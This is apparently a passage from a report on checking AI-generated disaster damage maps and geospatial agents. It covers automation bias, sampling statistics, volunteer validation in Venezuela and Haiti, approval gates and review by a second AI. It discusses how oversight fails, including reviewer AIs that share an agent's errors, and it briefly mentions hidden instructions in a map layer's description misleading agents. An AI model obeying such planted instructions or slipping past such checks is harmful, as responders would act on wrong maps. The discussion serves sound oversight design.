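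Responders may be less prone to automation bias because they have learned caution from false alarms and from bad data supplied by outsiders. Some evidence supports this. Skitka's students made fewer errors if they thought the aid failed more often, and West Point cadets were less inclined than the public to believe that AI is more accurate than people. But suspicion doesn't always change what people do. In the experiment by Paulus and colleagues, crisis practitioners used data they already had reason to distrust. Suspicion can also go too far, and a commander who dismisses a correct map of flooded roads may send an ambulance into the water.

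The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI-assisted annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. Volunteers who correct building outlines drawn by an image model do much the same work. They face the same temptation when they can accept an outline with one click but have to redraw a wrong one by hand.

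The resemblance is weaker for a coordinator in an operations centre. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen, while a coordinator may have to phone a field team to learn whether a building is standing. People tend to rely more on automation when it is harder to check. But if nobody in the field can answer, the coordinator has no contrary evidence to neglect, and a wrong decision would not be automation bias. A damage map also contains thousands of judgments, many of which don't affect the choice between two districts. Reports from the street can often reveal a mistake during the hours a coordinator has to act, whereas the pathologists never learned which of their estimates were wrong.

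The premise about time pressure has the weakest evidence of the four. The results conflict, and a 10-second countdown in a quiet room is very different from working in an operations centre on the second night after an earthquake, with phones ringing and several maps to compare. Fatigue and competing tasks might matter more than the deadline. The argument doesn't depend on this premise, though, because people also followed wrong advice when they had plenty of time.

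Responders will therefore probably sometimes follow a wrong AI map when they could have known better. The evidence doesn't support any particular rate for them, because figures such as the 7% from pathology and the 8.3% from West Point depend on the task, the quality of the advice and how researchers counted.

### Remedies and their cost in time

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. One group learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. Students who were told they had to verify every instruction followed an average of 3.31, and their difference from the ordinary training group could be due to chance.

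An office can give this kind of training before an emergency, so it takes no time during one. But Skitka tested the students right after their training, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next disaster. The training also did not reduce omission errors, which is a serious gap for damage maps because misses are harder to notice than false alarms.

In the same experiment, putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no detectable effect on either kind of error, and neither did having a second crew member share responsibility for monitoring. The second person watched the same display and also had arithmetic to do. Adding a second person is not enough by itself, but a colleague with a separate source of information might do better.

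A label showing uncertainty takes only seconds to read. In the aircraft experiment, some advisers were labeled as extensively tested and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with an adviser still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, so the label made almost no difference. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so a cautious label may also have discouraged cadets from accepting good advice. A note on an agent's map saying that its damage model is untested on the kind of building shown might help a trained analyst but have no effect on a minister's office.

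Explanations have been a disappointing remedy for automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Technical explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced people, and so can very simple ones. In an older experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, participants trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many as they had.

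Three participants who doubted the AI-made Japanese hazard maps also worried less once the researchers explained that the data came from public offices and that ordinary mapping software drew the final image. The explanation was true and addressed a reasonable fear that the AI had invented parts of the map. But it would have been just as reassuring if an agent had passed the wrong layer to that software. Reading an explanation also takes minutes that a coordinator could spend checking one important building.

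Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to verify the AI's answer themselves. Designers can help by making errors easy to correct, since extra effort discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment. A volunteer should be able to reject a damage label as quickly as accept it. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that make users pause and reflect just before they accept a recommendation. This pause also delays maps that are correct.

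Another form of friction is to make users record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. For example, a coordinator could use phone reports to list the three districts that seem worst affected, then open the agent's map. The coordinator would see any disagreement and could not mistake the agent's assessment for their own independent judgment.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer doesn't eliminate the bias. Participants in both the pathology and aircraft experiments did this, and some still followed wrong advice. How much it helps is uncertain, because neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

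At 10 seconds per building, an analyst would need ten minutes to judge 60 buildings before opening the agent's map. That is a short delay before a demolition order but a long one for a search team, so an office could ask analysts to judge buildings first only when the decision is hard to reverse.

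## How much of a damage map responders can check

An analyst who spent 20 seconds on each building would need 400 hours to recheck all 72,000 buildings on HASTE's map of the La Guaira coast. In an emergency, responders can check only a small part of such a map. They have to decide which part to check, and they need to know how much they can infer about the rest if they find no errors there.

### Checks that fit the time available

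An official deciding on an evacuation may have five minutes to look at a map. Soon after an earthquake, there may be no new satellite image to check it against. The Pacific Disaster Center issued its first estimates of the impact in Venezuela after six minutes, according to its *Saving lives during Venezuela's twin earthquake catastrophe* (2026). But satellite images typically take at least 24 hours to become available, Simmons, Lintott and colleagues report in *Disaster, Infrastructure and Participatory Knowledge*.

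Responders can compare a map's date, area and total with known facts in five minutes. The Venezuelan earthquakes struck at 18:04 on 24 June, and satellites that take sharp optical images usually pass in the morning, so an "after" image dated 24 June almost certainly shows the coast before the earthquakes. HOTOSM lists 18,430 buildings in the town of La Guaira, so an agent that reports 20,000 damaged buildings there has made a mistake or covered a larger area.

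Two totals can also differ because they count different things. PAHO's *Situation Report No.3* (2026) reported more than 2,500 damaged structures, while CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* (2026) quoted a NASA figure of 58,000 buildings that might be damaged or destroyed. NASA's data identify buildings with at least an 80% probability of damage, according to BBC Mundo's *El mapa satelital que muestra la magnitud de la destrucción*. Even if those probabilities are right, up to about 11,600 of the 58,000 could be undamaged.

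A believable total can still be wrong. Dividing UNDP's first debris estimate of 1.2 million tonnes by the 8,400 buildings that HASTE flagged gives about 143 tonnes per building. The later estimate of 2.1 million tonnes gives 250. The two products may not cover the same area, but either result is plausible for a mix of concrete houses and apartment blocks, so this check would not have shown that the first estimate was far too low.

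An analyst who has a few hours can look at the images again, starting with whether the building outlines lie on the roofs. Guo and colleagues had to shift their satellite image of İslahiye because the outlines were off by up to 5 metres. An error of that size could put half the outline of a ten-metre house on the street. An analyst can notice this in seconds, and correcting it may fix thousands of damage labels.

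A few hours is also enough time to compare the map with another source or call someone on site. Calls are hardest to make where the damage is worst. PAHO described telecommunications as unstable across the affected areas of Venezuela. CoMaps' *HOT* (2026) recounts that a volunteer who travelled to the hardest-hit area on the second day found no mobile coverage and relied on an offline map app. A coordinator should therefore record "no answer" separately from "no damage". Someone already travelling to an area that can't be reached by phone could check a list of doubtful buildings and report back on returning.

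Responders usually can't make field visits until they have days to spare, but the visits can reveal cracked columns and flooded rooms under an intact roof.

| Time before the decision | Checks that fit | Errors they can catch | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Date, area and total, and one call about the most important place | An old image, the wrong town, an impossible count | Wrong labels on single buildings |
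| Two hours | A second look at up to about 300 buildings, another source, several calls | Misread images, shifted outlines | Damage that images don't show |
| Three days | Visits to a random sample and to the buildings that matter most | Hidden damage | Rare misses |

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an analyst picks n buildings at random and finds that all their labels are right. If a share p of all labels on the map is wrong, each random pick has a probability of 1 − p of being right. The probability that all n are right is

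(1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean sample is still possible on a bad map, but it becomes less likely as p rises. By convention, the analyst rules out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After checking 59 labels and finding no errors, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the map's labels are wrong, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if an office used this test on many maps with 5% or more wrong labels, at most one in 20 would pass, not that a map that passes has a 95% chance of being good.

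The number of checks depends on how low the limit has to be, and hardly at all on the size of the map. An analyst needs about 59 clean checks for either a town of 2,000 buildings or a city of 150,000. The table assumes 20 seconds to look at a building in an image and 10 minutes to visit one, including a short walk but no long drive.

| Error rate ruled out | Clean checks needed | One person looking at images | One team visiting buildings |
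|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| 5% or more | 59 | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 50 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 17 hours | 499 hours |

Many damage maps would fail this test quickly. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the first ten checks will turn up at least one error 89% of the time, and they take little more than three minutes. An analyst with very little time can catch a bad map much more easily than confirm a good one. One error among 59 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 5% to about 8%, but the map can still be useful.

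The rule also assumes that the checker always recognises a wrong label. In practice, reviewers overlook some of them. If the checker catches only a share d of the errors, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d).

After 59 checks that find no errors, a reader who catches half of all errors can rule out only error rates above about 10%. If the image doesn't show the damage, as when columns are damaged under an intact roof, the reader catches none of the errors. Then d is zero, and the formula gives no upper limit on the error rate, even after 3,000 checks.

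### Errors that cluster

Damage often clusters, and so do the errors of image models that judge a building by its neighbours. In İslahiye, Guo and colleagues examined a 768-metre square in the town centre that contained a quarter of the buildings they scored in the town but half of the damaged ones. In another square on the snow-covered outskirts, all 38 buildings were intact. An analyst who sampled only the outskirts would learn very little about how the map performed in the centre.

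A sample drawn at random from the whole town avoids that mistake, and the rule of three still holds for the town's overall error rate. But the sample may reveal little about any one neighbourhood. Suppose a town has 20 neighbourhoods of equal size, and 60% of the labels in one are wrong while every label elsewhere is right. The overall error rate is only 3%, and a sample of 59 would contain no errors about one time in six. To rule out a 5% error rate in each neighbourhood, the analyst would need to check 59 labels in each and find no errors. That makes 1,180 checks in all, which would take about six and a half hours.

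Field teams face a further problem because they save travel time by visiting several houses on the same street. If one label on the street is wrong, its neighbours are probably wrong too, so the second visit adds less information than the first. With m visits per street, the number of visits is worth only

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent checks. Here ρ measures how closely the errors on a street go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if all the labels on a street are right or wrong together. With ρ at 0.3, for example, 60 visits to ten houses on each of six streets are worth about 16 independent checks. The error rate they can rule out rises from 5% to roughly 18%. If the team visits two houses on each of 30 streets, the 60 visits are worth about 46 checks, but the team spends more time travelling.

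### Places where an error would change the decision

If responders check a random sample of buildings, most of their checks will be on buildings that don't affect the decision. Suppose an agency can send tents to two of three districts, and a map shows 900 damaged buildings in the first, 300 in the second and 290 in the third. The first district will probably get tents even if many of its labels are wrong. A few errors could reverse the order of the other two, so responders should do most of their checking in those two districts.

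A second group of volunteers took this approach in Venezuela. While the Logistics Cluster, a group of aid agencies led by the World Food Programme, was planning supply routes, Zooniverse's *Planetary Response Network* (2026), a project on a volunteer research website, set up a check of road blockages and bridge damage. The check began on 26 June and covered 637 images, each needing answers from 15 people. At 20 seconds per answer, this is about 53 hours of work, which hundreds of volunteers could share. Zooniverse also asked volunteers to look for damage to ports and airports. One closed bridge can cut off a town, so an hour spent checking bridges may prevent more harm than an hour spent checking houses.

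Checking places chosen for their importance can't give the error rate for the whole map. If an analyst finds three wrong labels among 20 bridges, the error rate for houses may be higher or lower. The analyst therefore also needs a random sample. An hour is enough to check 180 places, so the analyst could check 59 random buildings and 121 places on which the decision depends.

### Checking for misses takes much longer

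An analyst can find false alarms by checking buildings that the map marks as damaged. HOT's image model, fAIr, marked 13,827 buildings in Caracas as damaged. If an analyst checked 100 of them at random and judged 70 to be damaged, the map's precision would be about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. Checking 100 buildings would take 33 minutes, although the images might not show enough to judge every building.

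Any damaged buildings that fAIr missed are among the 143,425 it left unmarked. If the analyst checked 59 of these and found them all sound, the analyst could rule out a miss rate of 5% or more among unmarked buildings. But 5% of 143,425 is about 7,170 damaged buildings, more than half the number that fAIr marked. The analyst therefore learns very little about the unmarked buildings from a check that would be large enough to be useful for the marked ones.

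To rule out a miss rate of 0.1%, the analyst would need to check about 3,000 buildings and find no missed damage. Even then, the map could have missed more than 140 damaged buildings. In Caracas, images from above don't show most of the damage, so teams would have to check the buildings in person. Ten teams working ten hours a day would need five days.

Inspectors had visited more than 22,000 buildings in Caracas by early August. Matching their findings to the buildings on fAIr's map would probably cover thousands of unmarked buildings and give a far better idea of what damage the map missed. If inspectors went first to the buildings that worried people, they might have found missed damage faster than they would have by visiting buildings at random. During the first days, a coordinator could also send people to unmarked buildings of a risky type, such as apartment blocks with shops on the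 ground floor.

### The volunteer check in Venezuela

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) tried to check its AI damage maps in Venezuela using MapSwipe, a phone app in which volunteers judge small pieces of a satellite image. HOT's slides, *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*, report that 600 volunteers contributed to its damage projects in four days.

HOT combined the results of fAIr and Microsoft's model on a grid of six-sided cells. Each cell covers roughly 2,150 square metres, or about a third of a football pitch, and can contain several buildings. HOT then showed volunteers only the cells that at least one model had flagged. It left the radar results out of this check.

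Several volunteers judged each cell, and they could answer only "damaged" or "not sure". HOTOSM gives the rule for combining their votes:

damaged share = "damaged" votes ÷ all votes.

HOT accepted a cell as confirmed damage if more than half of its voters marked it "damaged". Otherwise, the cell stayed "uncertain". With five voters, three "damaged" votes were enough, while a tie among six voters left the cell uncertain.

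The number of accepted cells is missing from both the slides and HOT's description of the data, although anyone with the data file could count them. Without this number, we can't tell how often the volunteers agreed with the AI. By 2 July, HOTOSM listed La Guaira as the only area with completed human validation. Work was still in progress in Caracas, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda. Naiguatá had no MapSwipe project.

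The voting rule removes some random mistakes. If each of five volunteers independently has a 20% chance of seeing damage in an undamaged cell, at least three of them will make that mistake only about 6% of the time. But if a shadow looks like rubble to everybody, adding voters won't help. HOT includes "Multiple people can be wrong as well" in the list of lessons in its slides.

Volunteers checked only cells that at least one model had flagged, so the campaign could not reveal damage that both models had missed. Their check could make the map more precise by removing false alarms. But if responders used only the accepted cells, any damaged cells that volunteers wrongly rejected would add to the misses.

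The same limit applied to towns without an AI damage map. The independent volunteer found 42 such places on the coast and noted in *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response* that there was nothing to validate in MapSwipe for them.

The available answers also made it impossible to mark a cell as undamaged. A volunteer who saw a street of intact roofs was counted as "not sure", the same as one who saw only cloud, so a false alarm could at best be labelled "uncertain". A coordinator can treat an accepted cell as more likely to contain damage, but shouldn't cancel a visit because a cell is uncertain.

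Volunteers also couldn't find a cracked column or a collapsed ground floor that the image didn't show, because they worked from overhead images, as the models did. According to the slides, remote checks are incomplete until someone combines them with field data.

The published dataset's name leaves out these limits. The International Charter's *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026) lists it as "AI generated, Human validated building damages". An aid planner could take this to mean that people had inspected the buildings or checked the whole map. A name such as "AI-flagged areas where most volunteers saw damage in satellite images" would prevent that misunderstanding.

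With a different design, the same volunteers could have searched for visible damage that the map had missed. If HOT had added 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged cells and collected five answers for each, the extra work would have taken about 83 hours at 20 seconds per answer, or just over eight minutes for each of 600 people. If the volunteers had found no damage, HOT could have concluded that at most about 0.1% of unflagged cells had visible damage, provided the volunteers recognised it. If they had found damage, HOT would have known that its map needed more work.

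The Planetary Response Network, the group behind the road check, has used other safeguards in earlier disasters. Simmons and colleagues report that volunteers first say whether an image shows any land at all. The image goes on to the damage check only if most of them say yes, which separates clouded images from images without damage. The network generally collects at least ten answers per image and records when a volunteer finds nothing to mark.

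The software can estimate how reliable each volunteer is without field inspections, by comparing the volunteers' answers with one another. It then gives more weight to those it estimates to be reliable. This helps discount careless answers, but if most volunteers make the same mistake, the software may give them more weight than the few who are right.

### The Haiti experiment

*Exploring MapSwipe as a Crowdsourcing Tool for (Rapid) Damage Assessment*, by Groß, Herfort and colleagues, measured how accurately MapSwipe volunteers assessed damage in the city of Les Cayes after the earthquake in Haiti on 14 August 2021. The 116 volunteers compared images from before and after the earthquake for 1,806 square tiles, each about 40 metres across. At least seven people judged every tile.

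Unlike in the later Venezuela design, volunteers saw every tile in the project area, whether or not a model had flagged it, and could choose between "no damage", "damaged", "maybe damaged" and "bad imagery". Because they saw every tile, the results could show damage the model had missed.

To test the volunteers' answers, two people examined every tile again and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They used the original drone image, with 2-centimetre pixels, while the app had shown volunteers pixels of about 16 centimetres. Nobody inspected the buildings on the ground, so the results measure agreement with a more careful reading of the same image, not how much damage both readings missed.

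Groß and colleagues tried different thresholds for the share of "damaged" votes. They compared them by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect map and falls if either precision or recall is low. The volunteers' best score was 0.63, at a threshold of 35%. Their highest accuracy was 0.83, at a threshold of 45%, but it stayed at about that level even at thresholds so high that the map missed most of the damage. Earlier MapSwipe projects had reached F1 scores of at least 0.90 on the simpler task of spotting buildings.

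A majority vote was therefore not the best rule in Haiti. For example, if five volunteers each recognise a damaged tile 60% of the time and wrongly mark a sound one 20% of the time, a three-vote majority finds 68% of the damaged tiles and wrongly marks 6% of the sound ones. Accepting a tile on two votes finds 91% but wrongly marks 26%. A search coordinator may prefer the two-vote map, and a repair planner the three-vote map.

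HOT's 50% rule in Venezuela may have been too strict for the same reason, but the best threshold from Haiti doesn't necessarily apply there. Volunteers in the Venezuelan campaign judged cells that AI had already selected, so more of the cells probably contained damage. Their satellite images had pixels about 33 to 50 centimetres wide, two to three times as wide as those in the Haiti images. Groß and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing from 50-centimetre to 15-centimetre pixels increased the number of damage tags by as much as tenfold. No accuracy figures are available for the Venezuelan campaign, and those from Haiti could easily overstate its accuracy.

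The researchers also compared the volunteers' map with a professional one from Copernicus. At the 35% threshold, the two maps had 54 marked tiles in common. The volunteers' map had another 586, and the Copernicus map had another 34. The maps matched on about 66% of all tiles, but about 63% would match by chance, given how many tiles were marked on each map. The kappa statistic, which corrects for chance, was only 0.16 even at the most favourable threshold.

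This doesn't prove that volunteers read images better than professionals. The Copernicus analysts used a satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels and published their map about 35 hours after the earthquake. The drone image was taken ten days after the earthquake. The volunteers' map may have been more complete, but it came too late for the first rescue decisions.

At 20 seconds per answer, seven answers for each of the 1,806 tiles would take about 70 hours in all, or 36 minutes per volunteer. The volunteers took seven days, so most of that time must have gone into waiting for people to take part. An organisation that could alert trained volunteers at once might finish such a check in a day.

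### When several AI sources agree

HOTOSM puts more trust in a result in its Venezuelan data when two AI models mark the same building. A second source adds less the more mistakes it shares with the first.

Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings, 1,000 of them damaged. Two image models, A and B, each find 80% of the damaged buildings and wrongly mark 10% of the undamaged ones as damaged. In the first case, their mistakes are independent. In the second, they share many errors, and B repeats 80% of A's false alarms and 90% of its correct marks.

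| Buildings marked by | Damaged | Sound | Share truly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| Both models, independent mistakes | 640 | 90 | 88% |
| Both models, shared errors | 720 | 720 | 50% |

When the models make independent mistakes, agreement between them raises the share of truly damaged buildings from 47% to 88%. The share rises only to 50% when they make the same mistakes, even though they then agree on twice as many buildings. An analyst who judged the maps by how often they agreed would therefore prefer the ones with shared mistakes, whose agreement is weaker evidence of damage.

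Shared errors also hide more misses, since both models would overlook the same 120 damaged buildings, compared with 40 if their mistakes were independent.

The value of the second model depends on two shares:

strength of agreement = share of correct marks it repeats ÷ share of false alarms it repeats.

This number multiplies the odds that a marked building is damaged. It is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 for the independent models, but only 0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1 for those with shared errors, even though neither model is less accurate on its own. An emergency office therefore can't work out how much agreement raises the odds from two separate accuracy scores. It needs a sample of inspected buildings that shows how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes.

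Such a test would be useful for the Venezuelan sources, which the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's slides describe as independent. Different teams built them, but they used some of the same inputs. fAIr's maps used images from Vantor and Planet, and Robinson and colleagues report that Microsoft used images from both suppliers and from BlackSky. Smoke, shadow or a poor viewing angle in a shared image could mislead both models and the volunteers who checked their results.

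The radar product uses a different kind of signal, so shadows and clouds affect it much less. But both it and Microsoft's map take their building outlines from the Overture Maps database, so neither can show damage to a house that the database lacks. fAIr drew its own outlines from images taken before the earthquakes, so it might have included such a house.

Similar totals are even weaker evidence than agreement on single buildings. In La Guaira, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda, fAIr marked 14% of the buildings as damaged, and Microsoft marked 12% of the cloud-free buildings along the same stretch of coast. Two models could produce these percentages while marking mostly different buildings. If their marks were independent, both models would mark the same building as damaged in about 1.7% of cases.

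Disagreement between sources can help an analyst decide where to look first. Where several satellite scenes overlapped, Microsoft's lab recorded the buildings for which the scenes gave different results. Checking these buildings is more likely to reveal an error than checking random ones. But an analyst who checks only these buildings will miss errors that all sources share, so the analyst should also check some buildings on which all sources agree, preferably with a view from the street.

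## Checking the agent's work and approving its maps

A reviewer who sees only the finished map can miss an error that is obvious in the record of the agent's steps. The undersized buffer around the leaking tank in Los Angeles looks normal on the map, but one line in the log would show that the software measured it in Web Mercator. Many other analysis errors also show up in the plan, the settings or an intermediate layer.

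### What reviewers can inspect

Reviewers can start with the agent's plan. Danish and colleagues describe how each planned step in GeoFaham has a goal, required inputs, an expected output and a list of the earlier steps it depends on. A reviewer can use this plan to spot a missing step before the agent starts work.

Once the agent is running, reviewers can look at the data and dates it has chosen and at each tool call. They need to see the tool's settings as well as its name, because agents often choose the right tool but give it the wrong layer.

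GeoFaham also stores summaries of the intermediate layers, which can expose a mistake before anyone opens a layer. The summaries include the coordinate system and number of features for map data, and the pixel size for images. If an agent's layer of damaged buildings has 72,000 features and its layer of all buildings also has 72,000, the agent has probably used the wrong layer.

Responders rarely have time to read a full log during an emergency, so they need a one-page provenance record that lists the data, dates, steps and settings behind a map.

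### A record for a map of cut-off hospitals

Suppose a river floods a district on 12 May. Two days later, a coordinator asks an agent which hospitals ambulances can't reach. The record for this invented case might look like this:

| Line | Entry | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which hospitals can't ambulances reach from the central depot? Asked on 14 May at 07:10 | Commander |
| Agent's wording | Hospitals with no dry road route from the depot | Commander |
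| Area | River district, 400 square kilometres | Commander |
| Flood outline | Radar image from 13 May, 18:20 | Program (date and coverage), analyst (outline) |
| Hospitals | 9, from the health ministry's March list | Commander |
| Roads | OpenStreetMap copy from 2 May | Program (age), commander (known closures) |
| Coordinate system | National grid, in metres | Program |
| Steps | Remove flooded roads, look for routes, list hospitals without one | Analyst |
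| Settings | Roads that touch the flood are closed, but bridges are open | Analyst, commander |
| Intermediate layers | 212 closed road sections, 8 hospitals tested | Program (totals), analyst (locations) |
| Changes of plan | Optical image showed only cloud, so the agent used radar | Analyst |
| Not assessed | 1 hospital outside the radar image | Program, commander |
| Result | 2 cut off, 6 reachable, 1 unknown | Program (totals) |
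| Approval | Name, time, permitted use, expiry time | Program (blocks release if empty) |

A program can confirm almost instantly that the image was taken after the flood began and that the three groups add up to nine hospitals. It can't detect that the river rose overnight, but a commander who knows this will see that the flood outline is 13 hours old and may be too small. The commander may also notice that the March list is missing a hospital that opened in April.

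An analyst needs to check how the agent treats bridges. A bridge's line on the map touches the flood outline even if the deck is dry. If the agent closes every road that touches water, it will close every bridge over the river, and hospitals on the far bank will seem cut off. If it treats all bridges as open, it will miss any that the flood has washed away. No single setting is right for every bridge, so someone should phone to check the ones on hospital routes.

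Software that the agent can't edit should write the factual lines. Even if the record is accurate, the map can still be wrong. For example, the radar may have missed water between buildings, and a reader couldn't tell that from the page.

### Automatic checks

GeoFaham runs three checks before each step. On the hospital map, they would work roughly as follows before the agent removes the flooded roads:

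1. The system checks that the agent has completed the earlier steps, such as fetching the roads.
2. It checks that the flood outline exists in the store of saved layers and isn't just an expected output in the plan.
3. It compares the layers' descriptions to see whether their shapes, coordinate systems, extents and dates suit the calculation.

If a check fails, the agent has to repair the problem or make a new plan.

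*Zero-Shot Satellite Image Retrieval through Joint Embeddings* (Walsh, Fawcett and colleagues, 2026) describes ECHO, a crisis-response system that turns a question into a plan and checks the plan as a whole. The plan is a graph in which each point is a tool and each arrow carries one tool's output to another. It can use only tools from a fixed list and can't contain a loop, and each output must be of a type the next tool accepts.

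| Error | Could these checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| The flood layer doesn't exist | Yes |
| The image covers only half the district | Yes |
| The image is from before the flood | Yes, if the system has the right start date |
| The software measures distance in degrees | Yes |
| The software measures a buffer in Web Mercator | Only if the check tests for distortion as well as units |
| The agent uses all buildings instead of damaged ones | Usually not, because both layers have the same type and extent |
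| The image model missed the damage | No |

GeoFaham's Orchestrator takes the disaster's date and area from the user's question, and later steps rely on them. If it picks the wrong disaster, the date check can pass an image from the wrong week because the image matches that disaster's date. A person should therefore confirm the place and date once, before the agent searches for anything.

The causes of failure on DORA give a rough idea of how many failures such checks might catch. A program could look for mismatches between tools and data. It could also detect damage codes that an earlier step had changed, by testing whether the requested code still occurs in the layer. If it caught every case of both, it would catch about 29% of the failures. The most common error is passing the wrong earlier layer to a tool, and these checks would probably miss most cases of it.

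Nobody has measured the effect of GeoFaham's checks separately, because Danish and colleagues never ran the system without them. With the older GPT-4o in every role, 93.8% of runs finished without an unresolved software error, but the final answers scored only 0.680 out of 1 for accuracy and completeness. With GPT-5.1 in the most demanding roles, the answers scored 0.952. Both versions included the checks, so the checks clearly let many of the weaker model's mistakes through, though they may have stopped others.

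### Approval gates

An approval gate stops a product from going further until a named person accepts it. ECHO has one before the run, when a person has to accept the whole graph. Its design also requires a person's approval before any tool marked as high-risk runs. This second gate works only if someone has marked the right tools. For example, an office would want to mark the tool in ECHO's library that posts alerts.

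The person at the first gate should compare the graph with the original question. ECHO's instructions to its language model include an example in which a user asks about flood risk in Valencia "over the next week", and the request is reworded to ask for a flood map based on 100 mm of rain. The rewording drops the time period and adds a rainfall figure the user never mentioned. A flood forecaster would probably object to these changes, which a type check would not detect.

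Approving a plan can't catch errors that arise when the tools run. Walsh and colleagues tested ECHO's image search with 76 requests for places affected by floods, droughts or wildfires. The search came within 50 km of a recorded disaster for 31.6% of the requests, and for none of the wildfire requests. A person could approve a sensible plan that uses this tool and still receive a map of the wrong area, so the map also has to be checked before release.

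In March 2025, as Cyclone Alfred approached Brisbane, ECHO supported Australia's National Emergency Management Agency and produced flood predictions 48 hours before the expected landfall. Walsh and colleagues don't report any decision the agency based on these predictions. They compared a simulation with photographs of the 1974 floods in one suburb, which tests the flood model but not the gates. Nobody knows how often people reject a bad graph or approve one by mistake.

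An approved plan also limits how the agent can respond to surprises. When an image search fails, GeoFaham may widen the range of dates, choose another boundary or switch to a different kind of image. These changes can keep the analysis from failing, but they can also change the question it answers. An office could let the agent repeat a failed search without asking, but require new approval for any change of area or date. DORA's test of planning without intermediate results suggests that banning all changes could make the maps worse.

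In *GeoAI Agency Primitives*, Zaytar, Sawahn and colleagues (2026) propose reviewing the work in smaller pieces. The agent would suggest labels or edits, and a person would accept or reject them before they entered the map. The agent would also be limited in how much it could compute at once, so the person could check partial results. They also propose measuring "suggestion bias" by comparing the errors in accepted suggestions with those in reference data. This could show whether reviewers were adopting the agent's mistakes, but the team has left testing to future work.

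One of the proposal's examples shows how a final check can be weaker than it looks. A user has 24 hours to map damaged buildings in Derna, Libya, after the 2023 dam collapse and knows the locations of a few destroyed buildings. The agent concentrates its sampling around these points, and the final check counts how many of them the map marks as damaged. The map will probably be most accurate near the points that guided the sampling. The check also can't detect intact buildings wrongly marked as damaged, so a map that marked every building as damaged would get a perfect score. The user could improve the check by saving some of the known points for it and adding buildings known to be intact.

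### Review by a second AI

A second AI could read every log and map in seconds, which no person can do. Its approval is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first AI.

Suppose an agent makes 100 maps, half of them wrong, and a reviewing AI approves 45 of the 50 correct ones. If the reviewer shares most of the agent's misunderstandings, it might also approve 40 of the wrong ones. Only 45 of the 85 approved maps, or 53%, would then be correct, compared with 50% before the review. If the reviewer made different mistakes from the agent and approved only ten wrong maps, 45 of the 55 approved maps, or 82%, would be correct.

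Using another model from the same company may not provide that independence. Danish and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade GeoFaham, which ran on GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. If all three models misread a damage term in the same way, the grader could mark the error as correct. But such a shared error doesn't easily explain GeoFaham's lead over the coding agent Codex, because Codex also ran on GPT-5.1.

For each task, the grader also had an expert-checked specification that gave the correct disaster, area and dates and the acceptable range of answers. A reviewer in an operations centre would not have one, so good grading on a benchmark is weak evidence that an AI can judge a new map.

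A second AI is more useful as a check if it works from different evidence. For the hospital map, it could get the hospitals from another list and calculate the routes with other software, without seeing the first agent's answer. If both agents use the same radar image, they can still make the same error in the flood outline. A hidden instruction in a map layer's description could also mislead both.

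A second AI's objections to the agent's work may be more valuable than its approval. If it flags the agent's road layer as out of date, an analyst can check that in a minute, so a false objection wastes little time. It is much riskier for an office to let the second AI's approval replace a phone call.

### What a human signature can guarantee

An emergency office can treat an agent's map as safe to use once a qualified person has signed it, but only if the signer can see any serious error, has time to look for it and has the authority to refuse the map. If an error gets through anyway, a correction has to reach everyone who copied the map.

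The signer's ability to spot an error depends on what the office provides. A finished map won't show that a data layer is wrong, but a provenance record might. Neither will show damage such as a cracked column under an intact roof. Even when the evidence shows an error, automation bias can keep the signer from acting on it.

If the agent makes maps faster than the signer can check them, a backlog builds up. GeoFaham took about 170 seconds per task, so it could make about 21 maps an hour, or about 170 in an eight-hour shift. A signer who spends ten minutes on each map can check six an hour, or 48 in a shift. If the office requires a signature on every map, the signer will probably start approving maps without reading the records. It would be better to require signatures only for maps that affect serious decisions and release the rest as unchecked drafts.

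The software's settings partly determine who has authority over a map. If the system publishes a map automatically when nobody responds within 15 minutes, the approval step only delays publication. A system that blocks the map until one particular person signs may hold up a rescue while that person is asleep. The office needs to name a deputy and decide in advance what happens to an unsigned map. It also has to protect a junior analyst who refuses to approve a map that a senior official wants.

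These conditions all have to hold for the same map. Suppose the evidence shows the error in 60% of wrong maps, the signer has enough time for 70% of those, and can make a refusal stick in 90% of the remaining cases. The gate then stops

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 38%

of wrong maps, even if the signer never overlooks visible evidence. The percentages are invented, but they show how a gate can fail more often than it works even when every part of it works more often than not.

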